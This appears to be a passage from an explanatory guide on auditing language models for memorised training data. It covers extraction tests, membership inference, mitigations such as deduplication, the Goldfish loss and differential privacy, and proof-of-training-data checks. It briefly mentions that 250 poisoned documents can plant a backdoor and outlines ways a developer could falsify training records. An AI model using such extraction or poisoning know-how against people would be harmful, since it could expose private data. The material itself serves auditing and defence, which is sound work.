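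Comma also reproduced passages that were not duplicated in its training corpus. In 6.6% of its unprompted outputs, the longest match began with 50 tokens that occur only once in the corpus, compared with 5.1% when the prompt was the opening of a training document. An auditor concerned about private information should look at these rare matches first, since reproducing someone's medical history is much more serious than reproducing a licence notice.

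Barmina and colleagues combine the rates into a propensity score:

rate in the ordinary setting ÷ (rate in the ordinary setting + rate in the extraction test)

A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. For OLMo 3, the score is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 9.0) = 0.08 with everyday sentences and 41.4 ÷ (41.4 + 9.0) = 0.82 with no prompt. The score doesn't measure how common reproduction is, because rates of 1% and 1% give the same result as 40% and 40%. An auditor should therefore report both rates alongside the score.

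The standard extraction test checks only whether the model continues the document in the prompt. Given the opening of a training document, the models in the study produced its true next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs. Most of the long matches came from other documents, so the standard test would miss them, and finding them required a search of the whole corpus.

None of these inputs is a sample of real requests. Users might name a book or its author, for example, which could make quotation more likely. The models also had not gone through post-training, which Barmina and colleagues warn could change the rates in either direction. An auditor of a chatbot would get a better estimate by running a sample of real user requests, with the users' permission, through the finished product.

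### Whether the weights contain a copy

Courts have disagreed about whether a model itself contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court found copies of song lyrics in ChatGPT's weights, in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA that is now under appeal. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures, because the model did not store its training data. It gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025.

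If the weights contain a copy of a novel, creating the model or downloading its weights copies the novel, even if no user ever asks for the text. Lemley and Cooper (2026) make this point about US law in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* and add that the copying might still be lawful as fair use. Liu and colleagues point out that a copy in the weights could also give a British court grounds to hear a case about a model trained in the United States.

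US courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy. Lemley and Cooper expect that, under current law, courts will treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if someone can extract that work without much difficulty. They consider this functional approach unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases the article discusses.

Under this approach, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, since the model produced nearly all of the book from the first few words. A passage from *The Da Vinci Code* with a probability of 10⁻²¹ probably would not count as a copy, even though a matched comparison shows that the model memorised it. It is less clear how a court would treat text that appears only after someone bypasses safeguards or fine-tunes the model. An auditor whose results may be used in court should therefore record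 the number of attempts, the cost and any changes to the model.

Evidence of extraction may also affect a fair use defence. In two US cases about training on books, the judges ruled for the AI companies on fair use and noted that the authors had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works. Liu and colleagues argue that safeguards that fail easily could weaken this defence. Cooper replies that extracting passages does not by itself show that readers could use the output in place of the book.

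Niva Elkin-Koren and coauthors argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) that memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to infringe copyright. An auditor can report what a model memorised and how easily that text can be extracted, but should leave the question of infringement to lawyers.

Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract those data from the model or obtain them through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. If a model fails this test, data protection law can apply to the model as well as to its training data.

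Extraction tests and tests of ordinary use are therefore both relevant to whether a model is anonymous. The Pythia model that completed 13.6% of the contact details in Subramani and colleagues' test would be hard to describe as anonymous. The test supplied the exact words preceding each item, and a developer could object that an outsider might not have them. But those words came from web pages, so a regulator might well decide that someone could find them.

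## How memorisation arises in training, and how to prevent it

Whether a model memorises a text depends mainly on how large the model is, how unusual the text is, how often it appears in training and when it appears. Developers can influence all four factors, but each preventive measure covers only some kinds of memorised text, and some measures may lower accuracy for small groups of people.

### Copies, corpus size and model size

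In an ordinary corpus, it is hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because the sentence was simple or because it was repeated. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated these two causes by inserting texts at random. They trained eight models, one for each combination of model size (1 or 8 billion weights), corpus size (100 or 500 billion tokens) and corpus type (with or without the inserted texts). The insertions included book passages, invented biographies and test questions. Each text appeared between 0 and 256 times, and those with 0 copies served as controls. To keep the counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 documents that matched an inserted text.

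More copies led to more memorisation. After training on 16 copies of a biography, the 8B model trained on the smaller corpus almost always picked the correct missing detail when given the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. On three of the standard tests, accuracy on the inserted questions rose after a single copy. Passages from popular and obscure books, inserted equally often, gave similar results. This suggests that models memorise famous novels mainly because the web contains many copies and quotations of them.

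The same number of copies had a weaker effect in the larger corpus. This seems to conflict with the poisoning experiment, in which 250 planted documents worked regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. But in that experiment, the models trained on more clean text were also larger, which may have offset the dilution because larger models memorise more easily. In *Hubble*, for example, the 8B models needed fewer copies than the 1B models.

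Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on the same data to measure how model size affects memorisation. The share of texts memorised grew in proportion to the number of weights raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, depending on the dataset. A model ten times as large would therefore memorise 2.5 to 6.8 times as many texts. The largest model also memorised 93–95% of the texts that the smallest one did.

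Repeated fragments contribute to memorisation, as do repeated copies of whole texts. Borkar and colleagues compared texts that were about equally easy for a model to learn, and counted how often their eight-token fragments occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. In one group of mathematical texts, the median count was 4,700 for memorised texts and 35 for the others.

### When the text appears

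The Pythia team expected its models to memorise texts seen late in training more than those seen early, but its first test found no difference. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, later found one using difference-in-differences, a method from economics. They compared how much a model improved on a batch of training texts with how much it improved on unseen texts over the same period.

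Suppose the average log-probability per token rises from −3.0 to −2.7 for a batch after the model trains on it, and from −3.0 to −2.9 for unseen texts. The estimated effect of training on the batch is

(−2.7 + 3.0) − (−2.9 + 3.0) = 0.2

The 0.1 improvement on unseen texts reflects general learning. The method needs only saved checkpoints and the order of the training data, with no retraining. But it gives only an average for each batch, so it cannot identify individual memorised texts.

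Lesci and colleagues applied it to 14,300 training texts and 2,000 unseen ones. The immediate effect of a batch was largest early in training, when the learning rate was high. Later updates overwrote much of that effect, and by the end of the first pass through the data, the final batches had left the strongest trace. Larger models retained more, while the smallest, with 70 million weights, retained nothing measurable.

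*Hubble* supports this with an experiment. A 1B model that saw the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread throughout. Developers who have to use sensitive data can therefore lower the risk of memorisation by placing it early in training and not repeating it. But recency doesn't explain everything. Biderman and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models absorb new text most readily 10–20% of the way through training, perhaps because they first need some command of language.

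### Unusual texts

Extraction tests mostly find text that exists in many copies. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, wanted to find texts that a model knows only because one particular document was in its training data. They defined the counterfactual memorisation of a text x as

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

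Accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. If accuracy on a text is 80% for models trained on it and 30% for models that weren't, the text scores 0.5, the difference between the two.

Training two sets of models for every document would be impossible, so the team trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Roughly 100 models were trained on any given document, and the other 300 were not.

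The highest counterfactual scores went to unconventional texts, such as articles in capital letters, tables and pages that mix languages. One all-capitals report scored 0.65, while a stock-market notice written from a template scored 0.04. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them could not learn them. Among documents with near duplicates, scores tended to fall as the number of duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Repetition makes a text easier to extract, but removing one copy changes little when others remain. The counterfactual score is therefore useful for checking whether a particular document affected the model, but checking what users will see requires an extraction test.

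These models had only 112 million weights and were trained on the same data 60 times, so their scores are weak evidence of how much a large model memorises in one pass.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why some rare texts stay memorised. The researchers examined how training updates affected 64 memorised texts in each of several Pythia models. For texts with more than five copies, updates from other data tended to push the weights away from memorising them, so the model needed repeated exposure to keep them. For texts with five copies or fewer, the other updates had almost no effect in either direction.

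### Predicting memorisation during training

If a developer could tell early which texts a model will memorise, they could change the data before finishing an expensive run. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested two kinds of forecast for Pythia 12B, one from smaller finished models and one from the 12B model's own checkpoints. They measured recall, the share of the texts memorised by the finished 12B model that the forecast had predicted. The shares of compute below follow from their rule that compute is proportional to weights times tokens.

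| Source of the forecast | Share of the 12B model's training compute | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Finished 1.4B model | 12% | 55.4% |
| 12B checkpoint after 23 million sequences | 16% | 50.0% |
| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 79.5% |
| 12B checkpoint after 85 million sequences | 58% | 71.1% |
| 12B checkpoint after 126 million sequences | 86% | 91.6% |

Biderman and colleagues (2026) summarise this study as showing that checkpoints predict memorisation better than smaller finished models, but that is true only of late checkpoints. For the same amount of compute, the 6.9B model predicted it better than the 12B checkpoint. The 2023 paper, corrected after an error in its analysis code had inflated the checkpoints' recall, describes both methods as similarly ineffective for the compute they use. Both were better at confirming that the model would memorise a text than at ruling it out, but a developer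 with sensitive data needs to rule it out.

Eichin and colleagues found that the loss on memorised texts diverged from the loss on control texts within the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. In Pythia 1B, a simple classifier that combined the loss with measures of how training updates affected each text was right 90.6% of the time at step 10,000, compared with 84.4% for the loss alone.

That test used 128 texts, half of them memorised, whereas memorised texts are rare in a real corpus. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts will be memorised and the classifier misclassifies 9.4% of each kind. It would flag 91 texts that will be memorised and 931 that won't, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. Calculating these measures for a whole corpus is also infeasible. For an auditor, checkpoints are more useful for finding when a model memorised a known text than for listing every text it will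 memorise.

The team also could not reproduce 10–20% of the memorised texts on the 2023 study's list, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers. Exact-match results can therefore change with the hardware, so an auditor should record the hardware used.

### Removing duplicates and high-risk texts

Repetition is a main cause of memorisation, so the obvious first measure is to remove duplicates. Lee and colleagues reported that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about ten times less often. To check that deduplication worked, an auditor can search the final training mix for near copies, then run extraction tests on texts that had many copies before the clean-up. The auditor should also check how many passes training made over the data. The deduplicated Pythia corpus was smaller than the original, so the models were trained on it for about one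 and a half passes, which reintroduced some repetition.

Deduplication is less effective at protecting facts. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies, and the models still revealed personal details. At high repetition, the 8B model trained on paraphrases recalled details from a name alone better than the one trained on exact copies. For private information, an auditor should count the documents that mention the person, however they are worded.

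Developers who fine-tune a model can also remove texts it is likely to memorise before training. Borkar and colleagues trained a classifier on the results of one fine-tuning run, using features such as how low a probability the original model assigns to a text and how quickly the loss on that text falls after one training step. They then used the classifier to rank new data by risk of memorisation, removed the riskiest 10% and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on the rest.

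| Data | Memorised, all data used | Random 10% removed | Riskiest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 3.72% | 3.65% | 1.87% |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.87% | 4.54% | 2.90% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| General web pages | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0% |

The random removal shows that the improvement did not come from training on less data. But the method was weakest on conversations, which are likely to contain private information.

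### Losses that skip some tokens

The Goldfish loss, which Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, leaves some tokens out of the training loss:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens included in the loss. The model still receives the skipped tokens as context but is never trained to predict them. When it later starts to reproduce the text, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually makes the output diverge from the original.

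Suppose a model gives each token of a memorised text a probability of 0.999. It will produce the next 256 tokens exactly with probability 0.999²⁵⁶, or 77%. If training skipped every third token and the model guesses each of those correctly with probability 0.95, the chance falls to about 1%.

Hans and colleagues choose the skipped tokens by applying a hash function to the preceding 13 tokens, so the same passage always has the same gaps. Choosing them at random would fail for repeated text, because the model would learn different tokens from each copy. Near copies remain a weakness, because one changed word can alter the gaps in the 13 tokens after it.

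In an extreme test, the researchers trained a 7B model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. With the ordinary loss it memorised 84 of them, and with the Goldfish loss, which skipped one token in four, it memorised none. Models trained with the Goldfish loss learn somewhat more slowly per token, but their benchmark scores were similar. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested the method on models with up to 8 billion weights, skipping only 2% of tokens. After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8B model's output scored above 0.95 out of 1 for overlap with most test texts, while the Goldfish models stayed below 0.4.

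Skipping random tokens during training protects short secrets less than long passages. If each token has an independent 2% chance of being skipped, a ten-token phone number has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of having no tokens skipped. For a 50-token ending, the chance is still 36%. Auditors should therefore ask for the skipping rate and test short personal details separately from long passages.

Auditors can also check directly whether the developer used the Goldfish loss. When one token in four was skipped in Hans and colleagues' experiment, 81% of the recitations first went wrong at a skipped token. An auditor with the code and corpus can work out which tokens should have been skipped and check whether the model's errors fall there. This should be possible for the Swiss model Apertus. According to *Apertus* (2025), its developers pre-trained it with the Goldfish loss, at up to 70 billion weights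 and 15 trillion tokens, and released the code, checkpoints and scripts for rebuilding the data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these measures that comes with a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit of data, and any set S of possible models,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

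A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so if training without a text would produce a model that recites it 1% of the time, training with the text can raise that to at most about 7.4%, plus a very small additional probability, δ. To provide this protection, the software usually limits the size of each unit's gradient, then adds random noise to the total before updating the weights.

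The guarantee depends on the unit it protects. Google's VaultGemma (2025), a model with one billion weights, has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If someone's phone number appears in ten sequences, the limit on the ratio rises from e² to e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is too high to protect the number in practice. To protect a person, the developer would have to treat all the sequences about that person as one unit.

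Google prompted VaultGemma with 50-token openings from its training data and detected no memorisation. But private training substantially reduced the model's performance, which Google describes as comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

An auditor can refute a claimed ε by experiment, but cannot confirm it with an extraction test. The auditor uses the developer's code to train many small models, adding a marked text to the training data of half of them, and then tests whether the two groups can be distinguished. If a test flags 30% of the models trained on the text and 1% of the others, ε must be at least ln(0.30 ÷ 0.01) = 3.4, before allowing for sampling error. If the developer had claimed ε = 2, there would be a fault in the code or the calculation. If the test finds no difference, the auditor still needs to check the proof, the noise settings and the privacy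 unit.

### Removing text after training

"Unlearning" methods try to remove a text by adjusting the finished weights, without retraining the whole model. Wei and colleagues tried three of them on the 8B *Hubble* model trained on the larger corpus. They chose half of the texts inserted 256 times as targets and kept the other half for comparison. A perfect method would make the model perform on the targets like one that had never seen them, and leave the rest unchanged. None of the three achieved this, and all three damaged the model's memory of similar texts it was supposed to keep.

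Biderman and colleagues' 2026 paper suggests a reason, citing experiments in which more than half of the successful attempts to produce memorised tokens relied only on parts of the network that handle language in general. Eichin and colleagues had more success by setting a very small number of weights to zero, which stopped Pythia 1B from reciting the sampled texts with little effect on control texts. But they chose the weights using the same texts and did not establish how the change affects other predictions.

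In *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026) leave the original weights unchanged and add a layer that compresses the network's internal activity just before it predicts a token. The layer substantially reduced extraction from four books but, like an output filter, it protects only copies of the model that still have it.

An auditor should test both the target text and similar texts that the model should keep. As with other safeguards, they should repeat the tests after further fine-tuning and, if possible, with any added layer removed.

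### Rare cases and small groups

Preventing memorisation can also make a model less accurate. Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that some tasks include many rare kinds of case, and that a training set may have only one example of each. A learning procedure cannot distinguish a valid rare example from a mislabelled one. If it ignores both, the model will be less accurate on future cases that resemble the valid one.

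Suppose a training set has one example of each of 1,000 rare kinds of person or thing, and each kind makes up one in 10,000 future cases. Together they account for 10% of future cases. If memorising the single examples raises accuracy on these kinds from 50% to 90%, a model that doesn't memorise them will be 4 percentage points less accurate overall, but 40 points less accurate on the rare kinds.

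Experiments with image classifiers support the argument. Feldman and Zhang found that removing the most memorised training pictures lowered accuracy on new pictures more than removing the same number at random. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) trained a classifier to recognise gender in photographs. Differential privacy lowered its accuracy more for Black faces than for white ones, widening an existing gap. Differential privacy limits gradients and adds noise, which does the most harm where few examples support a pattern.

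An auditor who tests for memorisation could therefore recommend a change that worsens the results of the bias audit. The risk is probably greatest with differential privacy, which limits everything a model can learn from any one unit of training data. Feldman's argument is about learning the right label for a rare case, which a model can do without reciting a document. The Goldfish loss blocks long recitations but lets the model learn from most tokens, so it may avoid much of the conflict.

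Average scores can hide the harm that removing high-risk data does to small groups. When Borkar and colleagues removed the riskiest 10% of their data, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by at most 1.6% on new text of the same type. If a group wrote 1% of that text, the model could become much worse at predicting the group's writing while the average barely changed. The texts with the highest counterfactual memorisation included several in mixed languages, so a filter that removes distinctive documents could disproportionately remove writing by linguistic minorities, as C4's word filter did.

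A developer should measure accuracy for each group before and after applying any method to prevent memorisation, using the same random seeds and enough examples from the smallest groups. If a group loses accuracy, collecting more varied examples from different people may both improve accuracy and reduce memorisation, because the model can then learn what the examples have in common without depending on any one person's text.

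## Checking which data were really used

An audit that relies on the developer's data record goes wrong if the record is false or incomplete. For example, if the developer left out a collection of web pages it had trained on, the auditor's count of "the nurse said she" would be wrong, and a memorisation test might treat texts from that collection as unseen controls. Outsiders can look for traces of a particular text in the model's behaviour, but these are usually faint. A cooperative developer can provide much stronger evidence, but has to prepare most of it before training starts.

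### Judging by the loss

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training set. The simplest test calculates the model's loss on the text and calls the text a member if the loss is below some threshold. This works poorly because loss varies far more from one text to another than it changes when the model trains on a text once. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.20 per token on a legal notice it never saw, and training on a poem lowers its loss on the poem from 3.52 to 3.50. Any threshold high enough to catch the poem will also flag the notice.

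In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how small the effect is. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's base training with 7,814 extra documents inserted. Each document had a partner from the same kind of source, with a similar length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which of the two to insert. They compared the result with the Allen Institute's original run, which contained neither. In 4,832 of the pairs, both documents were new to the model and the chosen one was inserted once. Training on the chosen document raised its log-probability by 0.022 per token more than its partner's, making each token about 2% more probable.

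The AUC, a common summary of such tests, is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The loss alone had an AUC of 0.519 in this experiment, and the best test that used only the target model reached 0.566.

### Comparing with reference models

A stronger test compares the target model with reference models, to separate the effect of training on a text from the text's ordinary predictability. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced the best-known version, LiRA:

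1. Train many reference models on random halves of a large pool of texts, so that about half of the models train on any given text.
2. For each text, collect the losses of the models that trained on it and of those that did not.
3. Measure the target model's loss on the text, and calculate how much more probable that loss is under the first group than under the second.

Suppose the losses on a text average 2.9 for models that trained on it and 3.1 for models that didn't, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the losses in each group follow a bell curve and the target model's loss is 2.9, that value is e², or about 7.4, times as probable for a model that trained on the text as for one that didn't.

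In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested LiRA at a much larger scale than before. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, and used 128 reference models for each attack. For models trained in a single pass on an amount of data suited to their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size. The attack worked better on models trained for more passes, and the AUC for one model with 140 million weights reached 0.797 after ten.

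Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training set, 713 were actually in it. Random guessing would have found about 500. For many other texts, LiRA's verdict was close to chance and could change with the random seed. The test also detected something different from extractable memorisation, because even the easiest of the 713 to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

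These conditions were favourable because the researchers knew the architecture, the training settings and the pool of texts. But *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) points out that an auditor with a single deployed model usually cannot train reference models. Even an ideal reference may not be enough. Banaei and colleagues had one, the original OLMo run, and their main test still identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

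Some texts are much easier to detect. With a threshold set separately for each source, the same test detected 52% of Stack Exchange posts, which are short and formulaic. Repetition also raised the detection rate for scientific papers, from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, though each figure for repeated papers comes from only about 100 pairs. An auditor therefore has a better chance of confirming that a model trained on a widely copied text than on an obscure one.

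### Successes that had nothing to do with the model

Many papers have reported much better results than these. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined eight published test sets and found that simple classifiers with no access to the model outperformed the best reported attacks on every set. The table gives the share of members identified in five of these sets.

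| Members and non-members | False-positive rate | Best published attack | Classifier without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and after 2022 (WikiMIA) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Captioned images (LAION-MI) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Scientific papers from before March 2023 and from that month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Scientific papers from February and March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

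The classifiers worked because the two groups differed in date, topic or the way researchers had collected them. On WikiMIA, just checking whether the latest date in the text was before 2023 caught 52.3% of members. Even a one-month gap left a difference. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", a model OpenAI released in March, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term linked to a conference with a March deadline.

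This shows only that such test sets cannot establish whether the attacks detected any trace of training. Researchers still build test sets this way. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs*, took members from The Pile, released several years earlier, and non-members from code repositories created after 1 January 2024. Newer libraries and coding habits could account for some of the difference their method detects.

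An auditor can check for this problem by training a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their words alone. If it succeeds, the groups are not a fair test. Another check is to run the whole test on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data and count only the accuracy above that baseline, as in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). Both checks are also worth running on the later-dated controls in a memorisation test.

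### How often an accusation is right

Even a valid test can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose a test catches 5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, and an auditor applies it to 10,000 texts, of which a tenth are members:

members flagged: 5% × 1,000 = 50

non-members flagged: 1% × 9,000 = 90

share of accusations that are right: 50 ÷ (50 + 90) = 36%

The test also misses 950 of the 1,000 members. The share of flagged examples that are members depends heavily on how common members are among the examples tested, and an auditor without the training data does not know this.

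| Share of texts that are members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 50 | 83% |
| 10% | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| 1% | 5 | 99 | 5% |

Many studies use test sets in which half the texts were in the model's training data. This makes a flag that a text was used in training look far more reliable than it would be in a search through a publisher's archive, where the share of texts used is probably much smaller. An auditor should report how reliable a flag would be for several plausible values of that share.

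### Testing a whole collection

A publisher may only need to know whether a developer used its archive, not which articles. Dataset inference combines the weak evidence from many texts. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the difference between a document and its partner averaged 0.022 with a standard deviation of 0.031. With 13 pairs, the standard error falls to

0.031 ÷ √13 = 0.0086

The average is then about 2.6 standard errors above zero. Thirteen pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the collection at a 5% false-positive rate. The test needed 87 pairs with a weaker reference, the public checkpoint from before the final training stage.

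A real publisher does not have pairs chosen by coin flip before training, and collecting more articles does not make up for that. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted also became more probable, by 0.042 per token, apparently because the model had trained on similar papers. Training on a particular paper added only 0.023. A publisher that compared its articles with unrelated texts could therefore wrongly conclude that a model had trained on its archive, when the model had trained only on similar articles from elsewhere.

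Unpublished drafts can also be a misleading comparison, even though the developer cannot have trained on them. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains that publishing a text changes what other people write, and the model may train on their writing. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained without any of the books would still give the Harry Potter version a higher probability, because reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles use that name.

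Their broader objection is that a false-positive rate must measure how often the test would wrongly flag a model trained in the same way but without the disputed text. An outsider doesn't know the rest of a commercial model's training data and cannot afford to train such models. Results on other texts can't establish this rate, because the model might predict the disputed text well even if it had never trained on it.

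### When the developer has rewritten the text

A developer who expects to be sued could paraphrase texts before training on them. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) consider a dispute in which a copyright owner accuses a developer before a judge who cannot see the training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on five kinds of text, using either the originals or paraphrases written by other language models, and then tested whether the originals could be detected.

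The strongest attack compared the model's loss with that of a reference model. On Wikipedia text, at a 1% false-positive rate, it identified 16.4% of members when the model was trained on the originals and 7.3% when the model was trained on paraphrases. When the paraphrases also left out section structure, names, numbers and dates, the attack identified 2.0%.

Ertan and colleagues argue that the paraphrased data were just as useful to the developer. Models trained on paraphrases averaged 52.8 on questions about the material, compared with 49.5 for models trained on the originals. But the model already scored 47.8 before fine-tuning, so these questions are a poor measure of what it learned from either version. The evidence that paraphrasing weakens the attacks is stronger, but some signal remained when the team fine-tuned all of the model's weights, with AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8. The team trained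 all of these models for three passes over the texts, which should leave stronger traces than a single pass in pre-training.

They conclude that membership inference alone is not enough to prove in court that data were used for training. Other evidence may be available. They note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

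### Markers planted in advance

Someone who plans ahead can avoid the missing baseline. For example, before publishing an article, a news site could pick one string at random from a list of 1,000, hide it in the page's code as a "canary", and keep the other 999 unpublished. Later, it would measure the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and rank them from lowest loss to highest.

The 999 unused strings serve as controls, as in the conformal test for memorisation. If the site accuses the developer only when the published string ranks in the top ten, the false-positive rate is at most 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. Zhang and colleagues prove that this bound holds if the draw is uniformly random and the string does not influence anything else in the training data. A meaningless string that no reader sees meets the second condition far better than a character's name. The site needs access to the model's probabilities,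 but it doesn't need reference models or any knowledge of the training set.

A single string that appears once may leave too faint a trace to detect, but a publisher can plant many. Suppose it draws a string at random from a separate list for each of 20 pages, then checks how many rank in the top half of their lists. If the model was not trained on the pages, each string has a 50% chance of doing so, and the probability that 15 or more do is 2.1%. This is a valid test of the whole collection because the publisher made the random draws itself. It should deposit the lists and the chosen strings with a third party before publishing the pages, so that nobody can accuse it of choosing high-ranking strings afterwards.

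Canaries cannot help with texts that are already online. A developer's filters may strip out hidden strings, and deduplication may remove repeated ones, so a failed test is no evidence that the developer left the pages out. Li and colleagues report that researchers have designed "fuzzy" markers, called copyright traps, to survive deduplication.

Watermarking spreads the marker through the text. The publisher's software uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists, then slightly favours words from one of them. A model trained on enough of this text will also favour those words. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected the pattern when only 5% of the training text had a watermark. Ertan and colleagues warn that repeated paraphrasing can defeat watermarks. The third kind of evidence that Zhang and colleagues accept is extracting a long, distinctive passage from the model,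 and this needs no preparation.

### Proof of training data

None of these tests can show that a developer's record is complete, because they work only for texts the auditor already has in mind. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a procedure for checking a developer's account of the entire run:

1. The developer calculates a hash of every training document, combines the hashes with a random number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed.
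2. The seed determines the initial weights, the order of the documents and which ones to hold out as a validation set.
3. The developer trains the model and saves a checkpoint after each segment of the data.
4. The auditor receives the data, code, settings and checkpoints, recalculates the seed, and checks that it gives the reported initial weights and order.
5. For each segment, the auditor takes a sample of about 1% of the documents and tests whether the next checkpoint fits them.
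6. The auditor looks for unusual jumps in the validation loss or in the distance the weights moved between checkpoints.
7. The auditor re-runs the suspicious segments and a few random ones, and checks that the weights end up close to the next reported checkpoint. An exact match is not required, because hardware introduces small random differences.

The first two steps prevent a fraud in which a developer with a finished model chooses starting weights close to the final ones, or constructs harmless-looking data that push the weights towards them. Changing a single character in the data changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the order of the rest of the data, so the developer cannot know in advance what the weights will be when training reaches a fabricated document.

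The fifth step relies on the trace that recent training leaves. As in Lesci and colleagues' study of memorisation, the auditor compares how much the model improved on a segment's documents with how much it improved on unseen text. To test the claimed training order, the auditor counts the segment's documents on which the model improved by more than its median improvement across the whole training set. If the claimed order were false, about half would exceed the median, and the probability of 65 or more out of 100 doing so by chance would be 0.2%.

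#### What it catches

Choi and colleagues tried several kinds of cheating, mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights.

| Cheating | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | A jump in the weights, and no trace of the earlier segments after the join |
| Inventing checkpoints by averaging two real ones | The checkpoints do not fit the documents claimed for them |
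| Claiming documents that training skipped | Too many of the segment's documents show little or no improvement |
| Adding undeclared documents to a segment | The weights move too far, and a re-run ends somewhere else |

The test for skipped documents detected even small omissions. To test for undeclared data, the team added 50% more web text or 5% computer code to one segment. Testing the declared documents did not detect either addition, since the model had trained on those documents as claimed, but re-running the segment detected both.

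#### What escapes, and what it costs

An auditor would probably miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the auditor re-runs 20 at random. If the developer hid data in 100 segments, the auditor has an 88% chance of re-running at least one of them. If the developer hid data in only ten, the chance is 18%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. This is a serious gap, because 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

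The tests in steps 5 and 6 add about 1.3% to the computing needed for training. The auditor calculates the equivalent of four losses for 1% of the documents, and each takes about a third as much computing as a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3. Re-running 20 of the 1,000 segments would add another 2% and would require hardware that can reproduce the original run.

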